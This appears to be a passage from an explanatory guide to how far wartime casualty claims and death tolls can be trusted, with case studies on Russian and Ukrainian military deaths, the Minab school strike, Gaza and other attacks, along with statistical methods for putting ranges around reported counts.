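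Splitting the claim into parts resolves some of this disagreement. Satellite images left little doubt that the bombs had hit the sites. It was much less certain whether centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) had survived underground, because nobody had inspected them. The delay to the whole programme depended on still more unknowns, including the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that international inspectors could no longer verify. "Obliterated" might be accurate about the buildings but quite wrong about the programme. Any later inquiry will also have to separate the effects of the June 2025 strikes from those of the 2026 war with Iran. The claim about delay should stay unscored for now, though Trump clearly made the statement before anyone could have known what remained underground.

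### Concealing one's own losses

Governments have strong reasons to understate their own losses. High figures can hurt morale and recruitment, and the enemy can use them to judge how weak a unit or an army has become. A government can publish a number that is too low or stop publishing figures.

Russia has both understated its military deaths and stopped publishing totals. Its defence ministry last gave a total in September 2022, when it reported just under 6,000 dead, according to Hrabchuk (2026), in *Report warns combined casualties in Russia's war on Ukraine*. In January 2023 it acknowledged more than 80 deaths in a single Ukrainian strike, which brought the confirmed total to just over 6,000, by the count of The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By then journalists had found the names of at least 12,200 dead, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Journalists identify at least 12,200 names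 of Russian service members killed* (2023), which also cites a conservative estimate of more than 24,000 dead. Russia had therefore confirmed at most half of its military deaths, judging by the names, and about a quarter, judging by the estimate.

That comparison uses figures from the same month. By late 2026 the official total was nearly four years old, and comparing it with current estimates would confuse concealment with deaths that came later. A chatbot that gives 6,000 as Russia's official toll without a date makes the same mistake of ignoring the figure's age.

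The independent Russian outlet Mediazona, working with the BBC's Russian service and volunteers, keeps a list of dead Russian soldiers by name. They draw on relatives' posts on social media, local news reports and statements by regional authorities. Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026) gives 286,000 confirmed deaths by 6 November 2026, which is a minimum. The list held just over 160,000 names in January, but the increase is not a count of deaths in 2026, because names can come to light long after a death.

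A much fuller source appeared in November 2026. Belarusian and Ukrainian hackers broke into Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency, and gave journalists its records of nearly all deaths registered in Russia since the start of 2021. The records do not include names. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) describes how journalists merged tens of millions of overlapping entries into 11,658,178 unique deaths. They counted at least 490,000 soldiers whose deaths officials had registered by the end of September 2026. Hancock's earlier *Official Russian Data Shows 450,000 Killed in War, Death Rate Accelerating* (2026) gave just over 450,000. Some early counts were lower because the first batch of files ended in August.

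The hackers oppose the Russian government, so the records needed checking. Journalists compared them with the list of names, the national register of inheritance cases, court rulings, other leaked registries and Rosstat's published statistics. They also used entries from the list that Mediazona had not yet published, so the hackers could not simply have copied them. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) argues that nobody could have faked so many records that match other sources. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, responded that only the defence ministry could release casualty figures and suggested disregarding all others (Meduza, 2026). His objection to who published the figure gives no reason to think it is wrong.

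The estimate of about 700,000 dead is less certain than the figure of 490,000. Some soldiers' deaths have not been registered, and the share of deaths registered late has grown sharply since 2024. Meduza and Mediazona used statistical methods to estimate how many unregistered deaths officials will register later. If they overestimated how many of the missing are dead, the total will be too high.

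Ukraine has published more than Russia, but its figures also appear too low. President Zelensky put the number of Ukrainian dead at more than 46,000 in February 2025 and 55,000 in February 2026. On 31 July 2026 he put it at about 50,000 (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russian losses KIA 14 times higher than Ukraine's, Zelensky says*). A cumulative total of deaths cannot fall, so the last two figures must differ in definition, precision or accuracy. Zelensky also said many soldiers were missing, but did not want to be "very open" about this because Russia would learn about the state of Ukraine's army.

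UALosses, a database that lists Ukrainian soldiers by name, included about 91,000 dead by early April 2026, according to Brussels Signal (2026). Zelensky's February figure is about 0.6 times that number, or at most slightly more after allowing for the two-month gap. Media reports have described about 186,000 of the database's entries as confirmed dead, but *Mapping the war*, by therootaccess, counted 81,734 dead and 92,576 missing in one version. The missing may include deserters, civilians and people who later turned up alive, and UALosses does not disclose how it checks that part of the list.

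### Current estimates for both armies

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses broadly the same approach to estimate losses on both sides. Its *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026) covers February 2022 to June 2026. The table lists CSIS's estimates beside the other main figures, all of which exclude civilians.

| Figure | Russian forces | Ukrainian forces |
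|---|---|---|
| Own government's figure for the dead | Just over 6,000 (January 2023) | About 50,000 (31 July 2026) |
| Dead listed by name | 286,000 (6 November 2026, Mediazona) | About 91,000 (early April 2026, UALosses) |
| Military deaths in leaked state records | At least 490,000 (end of September 2026, Mediazona) | None available |
| CSIS estimate of the dead | 400,000 to 450,000 (June 2026, CSIS) | 125,000 to 150,000 (June 2026, CSIS) |
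| Estimate including unregistered deaths | About 700,000 (end of September 2026, Meduza and Mediazona) | None available |
| CSIS estimate of killed, wounded and missing | About 1.4 million (June 2026, CSIS) | 525,000 to 625,000 (June 2026, CSIS) |

The leaked records make 490,000 a strong minimum for Russian deaths, and 700,000 is the best current estimate. Earlier outside estimates now look too low. On 27 May 2026 the head of a British intelligence agency said that nearly 500,000 Russian soldiers had died, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Over 225,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation*. In June, Dovhaniuk's *Russian media has confirmed the names of over 226 000 Russians killed* reported a range of about 371,000 to 528,000. Even the upper end is about 170,000 below the new estimate for September. Three months of fighting cannot explain that gap, because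 CSIS puts Russian casualties in 2026 at 30,000 to 34,000 a month, including wounded.

Estimates for Ukraine deserve a wider range than CSIS gives them. Northeastern University's *As wars drag on in Ukraine and Gaza, tallying up the dead* points out that CSIS based its January figures partly on interviews with American, European and Ukrainian officials, who all work for Ukraine or states that support it. There is also no leaked Ukrainian registry to check the estimate against. Estimates of Russian deaths rose once such records became available, and the same could happen with Ukraine's.

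Readers often confuse casualties with deaths. Casualties normally include the wounded, who may return to the front, so a soldier wounded twice can count as two casualties. Meduza's *Russia's military losses in Ukraine surpass any major power since WWII* (2026) warns that redeployed wounded soldiers obscure the true toll. Definitions also differ within one government. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 1, 2026* (2026) cites a figure of 42,860 Russian casualties in July from Ukraine's General Staff. For the same month, *In July, Russia lost almost 31,000 troops* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives 30,957 killed or seriously wounded, all confirmed in DELTA, a battlefield tracking system. The General Staff's figure may be higher partly because it includes lightly wounded soldiers and partly because it relies on weaker evidence.

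### Should a model halve claims about the enemy?

Military leaders in the Second World War often divided claims by two as a rule of thumb. This works well for both air forces' claims in the Battle of Britain. It is also about right for the F-86 claims if the Air Force's review is correct, and for the Vietnam body count if Lewy's assumptions are correct.

In other cases, halving a claim corrects far too little. Half of the Soviet claim at Kursk is 439 aircraft, still more than four times the German losses. Russian claims about Ukraine also seem to need a larger correction. Northeastern University reports that in December 2025 the Russian state news agency TASS put Ukrainian losses at about 1.5 million killed and wounded. CSIS estimated 500,000 to 600,000 for the same period, including the missing. To match that estimate, the TASS figure would have to be divided by 2.5 to 3 rather than by 2.

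The rule of halving claims errs in the other direction when applied to Ukraine's claim about Russian deaths. On 31 July 2026 Zelensky said that about 700,000 Russian soldiers had died. Half of that is 350,000, well below the 490,000 deaths that Russian officials had registered two months later. The ratio of Zelensky's figure to the Meduza and Mediazona estimate is about 1, or slightly more given that he spoke earlier. Its ratio to the CSIS estimate for June is 1.6 to 1.75. The leaked records, which come from a system that Kyiv does not run, make the lower ratio more likely. Halving the claim would therefore introduce a large error that a model could have avoided by checking the evidence.

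The factor varies so much partly because access to wreckage varies. British fighter pilots claimed nearly twice the true German losses in 1940, when much of the fighting took place over Britain and searchers could find many of the wrecks. In the second half of 1941, the same force fought over German-held territory and claimed up to seven times the true losses. In Korea, most dogfights took place over ground that the communist side controlled, so American claims depended heavily on gun-camera film. The side that holds the ground can also recover damaged equipment and hide its losses, which makes the enemy's claims harder to confirm or refute.

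A side that holds the ground can still overclaim. The Japanese claimed 13 times the true American losses that day over Rabaul, their own base. The Germans had no access to the wrecks when they fought over Britain in 1940, yet they overclaimed by about the same factor as the British. German rules normally required a witness or film before a pilot received credit, although some claims were accepted without either. Wreckage improves a claim only if someone counts it before the claim goes out, and good procedures can partly make up for having no wreckage to count. In Ukraine, drones film many strikes, which may help explain why Ukrainian claims about Russian deaths have held up better than most.

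When the only evidence is a party's announcement of enemy losses, half the claimed figure is a defensible best guess, with an 80% range from about an eighth of the claim to all of it. A claim of 80 destroyed tanks would give a best guess of 40 and a range of 10 to 80. This range is a judgment from a small set of cases. Historians tend to write about the most striking errors, so typical claims may be somewhat more accurate than those in the table. Film of each strike, or wrecks that reporters can visit, should move the estimate up towards the claimed figure. If the fighting took place over enemy territory and the claim came within hours, the estimate should fall to perhaps a third of the claim or less.

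## First death tolls after a single attack

Halving a claim of enemy losses is a reasonable starting point, but halving a first death toll would often be a serious mistake. When missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, Iranian state media first reported five deaths, but more than 150 people had died. Three days later the official toll was 168, which was slightly too high. Whether an early toll is likely to rise or fall depends mainly on what people counted to produce it.

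### How an early toll is made

Rescuers often supply the first figure by counting the bodies they have recovered. Hospitals add people who die on arrival or later from their wounds, but they miss bodies that families take straight home for burial. A local official combines these numbers, often by phone, and a ministry or broadcaster publishes the result. Each step takes time, so a toll published at noon may reflect what rescuers knew at ten. The toll usually climbs while the search continues.

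Other errors push tolls up. If a patient dies after a transfer, both hospitals may report the death. Explosions tear bodies apart, and the remains of one person may fill two bags and be counted twice. Officials may also count missing people as dead. After the attack on the World Trade Center in September 2001, New York's combined figure for the dead and missing passed 6,000, but the final toll there is 2,753. Relatives, employers and consulates had often reported the same person, and some of the people they named were safe.

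Officials sometimes estimate a death toll by subtracting the known survivors from the number of people they think were in a building. If 400 people were in a shelter and officials can find only 150 of them, this method gives 250 dead, including anyone who walked home without telling the authorities. It also tends to produce round numbers, so a toll of exactly 500 within hours of an attack is more likely to be an estimate than a body count. Gaza's health ministry, for example, later changed its early figure for the al-Ahli hospital explosion from 500 to 471.

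### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The missiles hit shortly after 11 a.m. on a school day, hours after the United States and Israel began their war against Iran. Staff had already started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children.

The human rights group Hengaw tracked the toll reported by state media as it rose from 5 to 24, 40, 53, 65 and 85, and then to 108 by the evening (*Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab*, 2026). A resident quoted in Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* said doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably an undercount. The match suggests that the official figure at that point was a hospital count.

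Within a day, the county prosecutor put the toll at 148, though Hengaw does not make clear exactly when, and Education Ministry officials put it at 149 and then 153, the figure in Nepal News' *Death toll rises to 153 in girls' School strike in southern Iran* (2026). The toll was 165 when the search ended and 168 by the third day. Iranian authorities later told the *New York Times* that at least 175 people had died, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) noted on 12 March.

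In April the prosecutor cut the official toll from 168 to 156, according to Airwars (2026). The new total consisted of 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and the fetus of a pregnant teacher. Later that month state television gave the same breakdown without the fetus, which makes 155. Dawn's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* (2026) and Middle East Eye's *Iran revises Minab school bombing death toll to 155* (2026) reported the figure, but both took it from Iranian media, so they don't confirm each other.

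The best independent check is Airwars' own list, which names 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Each reporting factor in the table is the figure given divided by the figure later established, taken here as 157.

| Date | Reported toll | Reporting factor |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February, first report | 5 | 0.03 |
| 28 February, later reports | 40, then 85 | 0.25, then 0.54 |
| 28 February, evening | 108 | 0.69 |
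| 1 March | 148, then 165 | 0.94, then 1.05 |
| By 3 March | 168 | 1.07 |
| By 12 March | At least 175 | 1.11 |
| 28 April | 155 | 0.99 |

Better identification of the remains probably explains most of the fall. A spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission said about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first. IranWire reports that officials had fully identified only 99 of the 168 people they were then counting as dead, and that families had to take DNA tests. If officials had counted one person's remains as more than one person, DNA results would have lowered the total. The prosecutor attributed the change only to detailed investigations, so this explanation is an inference.

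There were signs by 3 March that the total was unreliable. That day the judiciary's news agency published a breakdown, reproduced by Amnesty International (2026), of at least 110 schoolchildren, 26 teachers and four parents. The agency divided the children into 66 boys and 54 girls, which makes 120. Even with 120 children, the groups add up to 150, 18 short of the reported 168 dead. The April breakdown also has 120 students, and it adds three parents, the driver and the technician. Those five account for part of the gap, and the other 13 people are no longer in the count. The number of children was therefore probably about right within three days, while the total was too high.

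Some reports also gave the total death toll as the number of students killed. On 1 March the prosecutor spoke of 165 dead students. The subtitle of *The Children of Minab*, a report by the journalist Elnaz Mohammadi, refers to 167 students, but the report's introduction gives 168 dead, of whom 110 were students (Mohammadi, 2026). The figure of 165 was about 5% too high as a count of all deaths and more than a third too high as a count of students.

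Amnesty International accused the Iranian authorities of exploiting the victims' suffering for propaganda, yet the authorities' toll was close to the truth. The prosecutor's downward revision also deserves more trust than an increase would have, because it weakened a figure that Iran was using against its enemy. The old figure stayed in use anyway, and Iran's footballers arrived at the World Cup wearing "#168" pins. In the United States, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 dead in May. *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (2026), published by Senator Adam Schiff's office with a July letter from 25 senators, gave roughly 175. A chatbot that picks the most common number in its search results could easily repeat a toll that Iran has withdrawn.

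The exact death toll is still uncertain. Airwars gives a range of 157 to 168 and leaves two children out of its minimum because only one source names them. Its page, last updated on 8 October 2026, also gives a minimum of 152 in one paragraph, apparently from an earlier stage of the count. Two pairs of boys on the list have nearly identical names, so some entries may be duplicates. The most likely total is between 154 and 160.

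### Who hit the school

Iran blamed the United States. President Trump suggested that an Iranian missile had hit the school, and in the summer he still said, "I don't think it was us." He also told reporters he had not read the Pentagon's report, according to the Associated Press.

The physical evidence points to the United States. By 7 March Human Rights Watch (2026) had verified 14 videos and photographs from the immediate aftermath and the rescue. A day later the investigative group Bellingcat matched another video to Minab. It showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base while smoke was already rising from near the school. An Iranian news agency released the video, but Bellingcat checked the location itself. Weapons specialists also identified photographed fragments from the school as parts of a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to have these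 missiles. DW's *Evidence points to US role in deadly Iran school attack* (2026) reported that several news organisations had reached the same conclusion about responsibility. However, analyses that share footage are not fully independent.

American officials provided a second line of evidence. On 5 March two of them told Reuters that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. Six days later the *New York Times* reported that the preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) attributed the same finding to two officials. Officers had reportedly chosen the target using outdated data from when the building belonged to the base. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified it as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the information did not reach everyone who needed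 it.

These officials spoke anonymously, but they had little reason to invent a finding so damaging to their own side. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress on the record that his staff had reviewed 39 reported incidents and that only the one in Minab "correlated with a US strike". He would not say that the United States was responsible. The combined evidence supports a probability of about 98% that an American missile hit the school. Trump's denial hardly changes that estimate, because he offered no evidence beyond saying that missiles were "flying all over the place".

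The Pentagon has been slow to publish its inquiry. Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* said officials might classify the report, and quoted Trump's response when asked about accountability: "Mistakes are made; war is nasty." In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections. According to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, and its findings included flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI. No release had been reported by early December. The number of missiles that hit the school also remains uncertain. Witnesses described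 two, Iran's Education Ministry said three, and the Associated Press could not establish the number.

### Tolls that fell and tolls that rose

The Minab toll was only slightly too high at its peak, but an early Palestinian claim about Jenin was nearly ten times too high. After Israeli forces fought Palestinian militants in the Jenin refugee camp in April 2002, a senior Palestinian official claimed about 500 deaths. An Israeli army spokesman also said hundreds had died, then corrected this to hundreds dead or wounded. Israel kept journalists and aid workers out of the camp for days, so outsiders could not count the bodies. A United Nations report later put Palestinian deaths at 52 or slightly more, and the Israeli army accepted a similar number. The total is no longer seriously disputed, but the share of civilians is. Human Rights Watch counted at least 22 civilian deaths in its 2002 inquiry,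 more than Israel accepted.

The figures for the theatre in Mariupol, Ukraine, are not comparable, though they appear to show an even larger fall. Hundreds of people were sheltering there when a Russian air strike hit it on 16 March 2022. Nine days later the city council, citing witnesses, said that about 300 had died. In May the Associated Press estimated close to 600 deaths, using survivors' accounts and a floor plan to work out how many people had been in each part of the building. In June, Amnesty International concluded that at least a dozen people had died, and probably many more.

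Amnesty's figure is a verified minimum, so it would be wrong to say that the toll fell from 600 to 12. The researchers gave reasons to doubt the higher estimates. Many people had left Mariupol in the preceding days, and most of those still in the theatre were in areas that withstood the blast. But Russia captured the city, took control of the rubble and later demolished most of the building, so much of the evidence may be gone. The true toll could be from a few dozen to several hundred.

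Death tolls usually rise where rescuers can dig freely. When a Russian missile hit a block of flats in Dnipro, Ukraine, on 14 January 2023, officials first reported five deaths. The count had reached about 45 when the search ended three days later, and the final toll was 46.

Identifying bodies can raise or lower a death toll. After a Russian missile hit a gathering in the Ukrainian village of Hroza in October 2023, officials reported about 50 deaths, and DNA tests helped bring the final total to 59. A month after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, Israel lowered its toll from about 1,400 to about 1,200 after concluding that many unidentified bodies were those of attackers.

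### A systematic record of revisions

The Uppsala programme (UCDP) offers a broader record than famous cases, which cannot show how often ordinary reports hold up. It publishes "candidate" events every month and replaces them with vetted data once a year. Coders compile the monthly data before they can research every event in depth. At the annual review, they drop some candidates and add events they had missed (Högbladh 2026, *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook*).

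Hegre, Croicu and colleagues, who introduced the dataset in 2020, reported that a majority of candidate events eventually enter the annual data. That could mean 55% or 95%, so it gives a model only a weak starting point. The annual data also leave out events between parties whose fighting has never killed 25 people in a calendar year, so a real attack may be excluded because the conflict was too small. Suppose the monthly data contain 1,000 events and 800 enter the annual data. If all 800 were real, and 120 of the other 200 were real attacks in small conflicts, then 92% of the reports were true even though only 80% were kept.

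Death counts can change even for events that stay in the dataset. Coders mark an event "Check Deaths" if they expect the number to change, if the toll of a large attack is still unclear, or if the source gives only a summary total that they will probably have to recalculate. An event may also have a best estimate of zero and a high estimate above zero when reports support at least one death but the coders still doubt the source or who was responsible. These practices don't show whether counts mostly rise or mostly fall.

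Each event keeps its identification number between versions, so researchers can measure the direction of revision by dividing the annual best estimate for each matched event by the monthly one. A ratio of 1.2 means the count rose by 20%. Researchers should keep the ratios for large attacks separate, since events with one or two deaths would otherwise dominate the average and make it a poor guide to a case like Minab. A stable count may still repeat an early error in the news reports.

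### How far to trust a toll at three hours, three days and three months

The ranges below are judgments drawn from the cases in this section. They are meant to contain the true number about 80% of the time.

| Time since the attack | Basis of the toll | Likely direction | Range for the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours | Bodies recovered, search continuing | Up | 1 to 6 times the toll |
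| Three hours | Missing people, or a round number with no body count | Down | 0.1 to 1.1 times the toll |
| Three days | Search finished, identification incomplete | Either | 0.85 to 1.2 times the toll |
| Three days | Nobody independent has reached the site | Often down | 0.1 to 2 times the toll |
| Three months | Most of the dead identified by name | Little change | 0.95 to 1.1 times the toll |
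| Three months | Site destroyed or still closed | Unknown | As wide as at three days |

For Minab, a toll of 40 in the first hours would have given a range of 40 to 240, and the toll of 168 on the third day would have given 143 to 202, both of which contain 157. The first report of five deaths would have given a range of 5 to 30, which was far too low, and the first report from Dnipro would also have given a range that was far too low. When a large building has collapsed, a toll below about ten shows little except that people have died, and the number of people who were probably inside is a better guide to how high the toll could go.

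An enrolment figure used to test a death toll needs checking too. Hengaw was suspicious of the claim that 165 students had died because the prosecutor had put the school's enrolment at 170. The suspicion was justified, since about 120 students had died, but the Education Ministry put enrolment at 264. A model should also check that any breakdown adds up to the total, and whether a figure covers students, civilians or everyone who died.

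In the first hours, a useful answer about Minab would have been: "State media report 40 deaths, but rescuers are still searching a collapsed school. The toll will probably rise, and could pass 200." By the third day, the model should have given about 165 as its best estimate and warned that identifying victims could raise or lower the number. It should not have kept predicting a steep rise after the search had ended.

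## Running totals of a war's dead

The toll of a single attack usually settles within weeks, but the total for a whole war can keep changing for decades. People use "death toll" for four different quantities, which causes much of the confusion.

A *verified minimum* counts deaths that have been documented one by one. An *official count* is the total a government or other authority publishes under its own rules, which may require a body in a morgue or allow a form from a relative. An *estimate of violent deaths* also includes those that nobody recorded. The broadest figure adds deaths from hunger, disease and lack of medical care, and it may include every death in the period or only the number above the peacetime level.

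Suppose a human rights group in Borland has the names of 8,000 dead and the health ministry has registered 11,000. One survey estimates 16,000 violent deaths, and another estimates 25,000 excess deaths, including those from hunger and disease. All four figures could be right, because each measures something different. A chatbot that answered "between 8,000 and 25,000" would present them as uncertainty about a single number.

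### Do guesses run high and counts run low?

Counts are likely to be too low because they leave out deaths that nobody reported. Guesses made during a war are more likely to be too high, since they don't have to match any records. The common figures of 200,000 and 250,000 dead in Bosnia were both more than double the later list of names. Some guesses for Bosnia were low, however. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which estimates ranged from about 25,000 to 329,000.

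The guesses for Kosovo also varied in accuracy. In May 1999 the US defense secretary, William Cohen, said that about 100,000 men of military age were missing and might be dead. A month later a British minister, Geoff Hoon, estimated from refugees' accounts that around 10,000 people had been killed in massacres. The *Kosovo Memory Book* lists 9,790 violent deaths for the main months of the war, including fighters and victims of NATO bombing. Cohen's figure, if read as a death toll, was about ten times too high, while Hoon's was roughly right.

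UCDP's count for Kosovo was much too low. Its best estimates for January 1998 to June 1999 add up to 3,629 deaths, about a third of the killings on the register for those months. Its high estimates add up to 8,801, or 80.5% of the register's total. The shortfall was worst between March and June 1999, when violence peaked and there were more attacks each day than reporters could follow. Grouping the register's names by place and date gives roughly 3,500 deadly events, and only 6% of them match an event in UCDP's best estimates. Large massacres were much more likely to appear in UCDP's data than killings of one or two people.

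For most months of 1998, however, UCDP recorded too many deaths, because some reports summarised several months and included deaths it had already entered separately. Coverage was also unusually complete for deaths outside Kosovo, mostly from NATO air strikes, which the government in Belgrade had an interest in publicising.

Even so, UCDP's best estimates correctly showed whether violence had risen or fallen in each of the 17 months that can be compared with the previous month. A model could therefore have given a probability near 100% that killings rose in April 1999, while giving a wide range for how many there were. This will not work for every war, since an older version of UCDP's data missed the worst escalation in Bosnia.

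The expected pattern therefore has many exceptions. For example, outside estimates of Russia's military dead were informed guesses that turned out too low.

### Putting a range around a count

If counts tend to be low, a model needs an estimate of how low. The preprint *The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey of 13 coders who compile UCDP's data. For each of 19 reported tolls, from 0 to 100,000, the coders rated how likely it was that the true number lay in various ranges. For an event with 13 reported deaths, one coder gave a probability of about 64% to exactly 13 deaths, 15% to fewer and 21% to more.

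The researchers then looked for a formula that reproduced these judgments and could be applied to any reported number. The best one mixes two parts:

distribution of the true toll = *w* × (spike at the reported number) + (1 − *w*) × (lopsided curve).

The weight *w* is the probability placed directly on the reported number. The curve is a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side. Its peak and width grow with the reported toll.

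For an event in which UCDP reports 100 deaths, the preprint's coefficients give a *w* of 0.42 and a curve that peaks at 133. This implies a 42% chance that the true number is exactly 100, a 4% chance that it is lower and a 54% chance that it is higher. The average is 131, with a 90% chance that the true number is below about 190. Corrections are proportionally larger for small events. For an event with one reported death, the average is about double the report. Above roughly 23,000 deaths, the coders thought reported figures were slightly too high on average.

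Some recorded numbers are less exact than they look. UCDP enters 3 when a source reports "many" deaths and 24 when it reports "dozens". The coders took this into account and suspected that "dozens" was sometimes an exaggeration.

To estimate a war's total deaths, the researchers drew a random toll for each event, added up the tolls and repeated this 1,000 times. In Syria, where most events from 2020 to 2022 were small, the result was almost 60% above UCDP's total. In Ethiopia it was close to UCDP's, because a single entry accounted for 75,340 deaths. The range for Ethiopia was much wider, with about a 10% chance that the total was at least 10,000 too low and a similar chance that it was at least 10,000 too high.

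Randahl's *uncertainUCDP* (2026), a free software package, lets anyone run these calculations. The results reflect what coders believe, and the researchers did not fit the model to lists of names. The model also covers only reported events. Raising UCDP's best estimate for Kosovo by 60%, as in Syria, would give about 5,800 deaths, barely half the number on the register, because UCDP had no entry for most of the killings. The model also draws each event's toll separately, which lets errors cancel out. If one biased source supplied hundreds of the reports, the errors would add up instead, and the true range would be wider.

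### Gaza

Gaza's health ministry belongs to a government run by Hamas, so its death toll for the war that began in October 2023 is a claim by one side. The ministry had a good record for accuracy before that war.

| War | Health ministry | United Nations | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2009 | 1,440 | 1,385 | 1,166 |
| 2014 | 2,310 | 2,251 | 2,125 |
| 2021 | 260 | 256 | No comparable total |

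The ministry's totals were 2 to 4% higher than the UN's. Israel's totals are a stronger check, because UN investigators drew partly on the ministry's records. The ministry's total was nearly a quarter higher than Israel's in the first war and 9% higher in 2014.

Hamas's own account of who had died was much less reliable. It initially said that 48 of its fighters had died in the 2008–2009 war. In 2010 its interior minister gave figures totaling 600 to 700, including police and security personnel, close to Israel's count of 709.

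At the start of the current war, hospitals recorded each body in a central system with a name, identity number, age and sex. Within weeks, many hospitals in the north had stopped working. The ministry began adding deaths from media reports and, from early 2024, from an online form for relatives. A committee later reviewed such reports. In December 2025 the ministry still said its figures covered only the cases that hospitals had been able to receive, according to IMEMC, a Palestinian news service. The ministry asked families to register the dead and missing.

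The total therefore rises even when few people are dying. In one week of December 2025 the ministry reported 14 people killed and seven bodies recovered from rubble, which brought the toll to 70,668, according to OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office. By mid-June 2026 the toll had passed 73,000, and nearly 1,000 people had been killed since the ceasefire of October 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000 as Israel launches strikes* (2026). So at least 1,300 of the roughly 2,300 deaths added since December must have been older deaths. A chatbot that treated the difference between the two totals as recent killings would give more than double the real number. By 5 November the toll was 74,618, according to WAFA's *Gaza death toll rises to 74,618 since October 2023, with 175,925 injured* (2026).

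The list has also contained errors. Sky News reported in April 2025 that the ministry had removed 1,852 names since the previous October, after finding that some people had died naturally and others were alive in prison. The removed names made up about 4% of the list at the time, and almost all had come through the online form. Removing them made the list more trustworthy, but the errors had stayed on it for months.

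Two independent studies found that the ministry had missed far more deaths than it had wrongly included. Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues used the overlap between hospital records, the online form and social media obituaries to estimate 64,260 deaths from injuries by the end of June 2024 (95% interval 55,298 to 78,525). The ministry had counted 37,877, or 59% of that estimate. Michael Spagat and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households and estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025 (interval 63,600 to 86,800). The ministry had counted about 46,000 by then, or 61% of the estimate.

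The two studies used different methods and reached almost the same correction. Spagat had criticized the high estimate for Iraq, so he was also unlikely to exaggerate. Both studies could still have missed families in which everyone had died.

The household survey also estimated 8,540 excess deaths from causes other than violence, or about one for every nine violent deaths. A letter in *The Lancet* in July 2024 assumed four indirect deaths for every direct one and suggested that the war could eventually cause 186,000 deaths. That figure included deaths in later years, so it isn't directly comparable with the survey's, but many people quoted it as the number already dead.

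Israel has objected that Hamas controls the ministry, that the toll does not separate fighters from civilians, and that it includes natural deaths and victims of Palestinian rockets that fell short. The first two points are true, but neither shows that the total is too high. The removed names partly support the third, but the deaths wrongly included are far fewer than the deaths missing from the toll.

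Later Israeli statements have come close to the ministry's numbers. In September 2025 Herzi Halevi, who had led the military for most of the war, said more than 10% of Gaza's 2.2 million people had been killed or injured, which matched the ministry's combined figure. In January 2026 Israeli media quoted military officials who accepted that about 70,000 people had died, not counting those under the rubble. A military spokesman responded that the figure was not official data.

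A reasonable best estimate of violent deaths by late 2026 is about 90,000. It adds the ministry's counts of later killings, most of them in the offensive of March to October 2025, to the survey's 75,200. A range of 75,000 to 105,000 allows for error in the survey and for later deaths that the ministry has missed.

The civilian share is less certain than the total. In the first months of the war, officials often said that 70% of the dead were women and children. In May 2024 the UN began to break down only the 24,686 deaths for which the ministry had fully identified the person, and 52% of those were women and children. Many news reports mistook the change for a cut in the total, which had stayed at about 35,000. Such breakdowns still lag behind the total. OCHA's *Reported impact snapshot* (2026), dated 1 July, covers only people identified by the end of 2025, so dividing its number of children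 by the current toll would understate their share.

Even a correct breakdown by age and sex does not give the civilian share, because many of the men were civilians. The share depends on how many fighters died and on the total toll. If Israel's claim of nearly 20,000 dead fighters in January 2025 was right, civilians were 57% of the ministry's toll at the time but 73% of the survey's estimate. Counting only the 8,900 fighters named in the leaked database would make civilians about 83% of the ministry's toll in May 2025. Most of the dead were almost certainly civilians, and a share of 65 to 85% fits the evidence best.

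### When hostile sources agree about Iran

In April 2026, soon after a ceasefire in the Iran war, an Iranian state foundation put the death toll at 3,468. The Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), a US-based group critical of the Iranian government, had already counted at least 3,636. The two figures, both given in The Vibes' *Iran puts war death toll above 3,400 as fragile ceasefire holds* (2026), differ by less than 5%.

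The agreement is good evidence that neither source had invented thousands of deaths. Iran's government had reasons to publicise civilian deaths and hide military ones, and HRANA had no reason to protect the government. The agreement is much weaker evidence that the count was complete. Internet traffic in Iran had fallen to about 1% of its normal level, according to CIVIC (2026), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, and Agence France-Presse could not visit the sites of the strikes. The officials and the activists might both have missed a death in a remote garrison.

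Sources with similar totals may not have counted the same people. For lists of 3,468 and 3,636 names, the formula for overlapping lists estimates the total as 3,468 × 3,636 divided by the number of names on both. If 3,300 names overlapped, the estimate would be about 3,800, but if only 1,800 did, it would be about 7,000. The published totals would be the same either way, so researchers would have to match the names to tell which estimate applies. If both lists missed the same people, the true number would be higher still.

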